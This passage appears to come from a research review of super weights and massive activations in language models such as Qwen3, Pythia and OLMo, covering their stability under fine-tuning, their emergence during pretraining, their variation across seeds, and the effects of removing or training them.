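One of the tuned Qwen releases is specialised in step-by-step reasoning, so the same experts survived quite different kinds of further training.

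This is again unsurprising, given the size of the gap. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest outputs of the three super experts were 744, 540 and 430, while the next expert's was only 63.5. To change the set of super experts, fine-tuning would have to shrink the third expert's largest output almost sevenfold or enlarge another expert's by as much.

Agreement between experts is also coarser evidence than agreement between weights, because each expert in this Qwen model contains about 4.7 million weights. Su and colleagues found the individual super weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B, one in each super expert, but don't list them for the other releases. The evidence about single weights therefore comes mainly from the two tuned models that Yu and colleagues checked and from LLaVA.

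Subramanian and colleagues report that super weights hardly change during LoRA training, but this is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general. They applied LoRA only to the attention layers, and most of the super weights they measured were in the down-projections, which therefore could not change.

### When the extreme channels settle

In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) followed extreme channels through pretraining, ranking channels by their size at the sink token. In the default run of Pythia-410m, the final top three channels were already in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000. The same three channels ranked highest for ten unrelated passages of text.

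Below the top three, the order was less settled. The ranks at step 8,000 correlated at about 0.5 to 0.7 with the final ranks, and the channel in fourth place later collapsed. In a smaller model with 51 million parameters, the largest channel was first channel 221, then 308, and then 207 from about step 5,000 of 40,000 onward. So the top channels settled early in both models, but not in the first steps, when training is most sensitive to small disturbances.

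The top three channels kept growing relative to the rest long after their identities had settled. Their share of the sink token's total squared size rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end of the Pythia run. Cherilyn and Safaai found the reverse order in OLMo 2, where importance became concentrated before the identities of the important units settled. But the two studies measured different things, and three extreme channels are much easier to tell apart from the rest than the top 1% of hidden units are.

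The overall scale of the stream also depends on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. McClendon and colleagues continued training the 51-million-parameter model from near the peak of its massive activation. A typical channel at the sink shrank by 11% with weight decay, even at a constant learning rate, but kept growing without it. Across runs with different settings, the peak of the massive activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of the decay, so four times as much decay about halved the peak.

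A massive activation may return after it is deleted. When McClendon and colleagues zeroed the weights that write to the largest channel and resumed training, the activation came back on the same channel. They argue, however, that a suppressed sink will re-form on other channels, and cite their comparison of seeds as confirmation. That comparison used separate runs trained from scratch, so it can't show what happens after a deletion.

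All these results are about channels. Many weights in many layers contribute to a channel's value, and McClendon and colleagues did not check whether the same individual weights kept contributing to the top three channels.

### New seeds, new channel numbers

McClendon and colleagues also compared models trained from different seeds:

| Model | Seed | Three largest channels at the sink |
|---|---|---|
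| Pythia-410m | Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia-410m | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia-410m | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |
| 51-million-parameter model | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| 51-million-parameter model | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |

The three Pythia runs have no top channel in common. The paper concludes that the top channels arise at random during training and are not fixed in advance by the architecture. This is right, but the lack of overlap doesn't show whether the models work differently, because channel numbers are as arbitrary as those of hidden units. Pythia-410m has 1,024 channels, so two random sets of three would share a channel less than 1% of the time.

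The seeds also differed in ways that renumbering the channels can't remove. The number of sink channels varied from one to three, the massive activation began in different layers, and the sink token was not always the first token. A new seed can therefore change how the mechanism is arranged as well as which channels it uses, although every run still developed a sink with a few large channels.

Super weights vary similarly between separately developed models. Yu and colleagues list one in layer 24 of OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers, although they describe super weights as always being in an early layer. OLMo-7B has four super weights, each in a different layer, and all of them write to channel 269. The coordinates of super weights in one model therefore can't be used to find those in another model trained from scratch.

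The search is easy to repeat. Yu and colleagues run the model once on a single prompt and look for a layer where both the input and the output of the down-projection contain a spike. The input spike's position gives the super weight's column, and the output spike's position gives its row. They then remove that weight and search again, continuing until the largest activations have mostly disappeared.

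### Large weights that do nothing

Ranking weights by size is not a substitute for this search. Subramanian and colleagues removed weights from ten models. In five, they used the coordinates from Yu and colleagues' spike search, and in the other five they simply removed the two largest weights in the down-projections. These are four of the ten:

| Model | How the weights were chosen | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
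|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Spikes | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| Phi-3-mini | Spikes | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Size | 11.96 | 11.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Size | 12.21 | 12.21 |

Removing the largest weights had no measurable effect in any of the five models. The largest weights in the Qwen model are bigger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 compared with 0.83), so their size alone can't make them critical.

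Subramanian and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the damage from removing super weights "does not universally apply to all LLMs", but their experiment doesn't show this because they didn't search for spikes in the five models where removing weights did no damage. Su and colleagues did search in one of the five, Llama-3.2-1B, and found four super weights, all in column 1417. Using a different method, Mao and colleagues identified the same column as the one that dominates the massive activation. When Su and colleagues removed the four weights, the model could no longer solve 3x + 7 = 25 and repeated fragments of words instead. Removing random weights did no harm. This is only one example, but the output was so badly damaged that chance is an unlikely explanation.

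### Training only the critical weights

It might seem sensible to fine-tune a model through its most critical weights. Subramanian and colleagues tried this on OLMo-1B with easy science questions that have four possible answers, so guessing gives about 25%:

| What they trained | Number of trained values | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.7% |
| Top "super weights" | 100 | 25.3% |
| Top "super weights" | 4,096 | 26.3% |
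| Top "super weights" and their neighbours | about 36,900 | 25.6% |
| Random weights in the down-projections | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| LoRA on the attention layers | 2.1 million | 66.9% |

Training the selected weights ruined the model, while training the same number of random ones improved it slightly. On OLMo-7B, training the selected weights again gave accuracy near 25%. The paper suggests that changing a very large weight causes a large change in the signal, which produces a larger gradient and a larger update, but it does not test this feedback loop directly.

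Most of the selected weights were probably not super weights. The paper describes them in one place as the largest weights and in another as the coordinates from the spike search. But Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, and the spike search found only 58 positions using 1,000 samples of text. It can't have supplied all 4,096 selected weights, so most were probably chosen for their size. The experiment therefore shows that training only a model's largest weights can be destructive, but not that the super weights among them caused the damage.

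The random control used only one seed. The same LoRA method averaged 62.9% over ten seeds in another of the paper's experiments, so differences of a few points in the table may not be reliable. The fall to 25% is too large to dismiss as variation between seeds.
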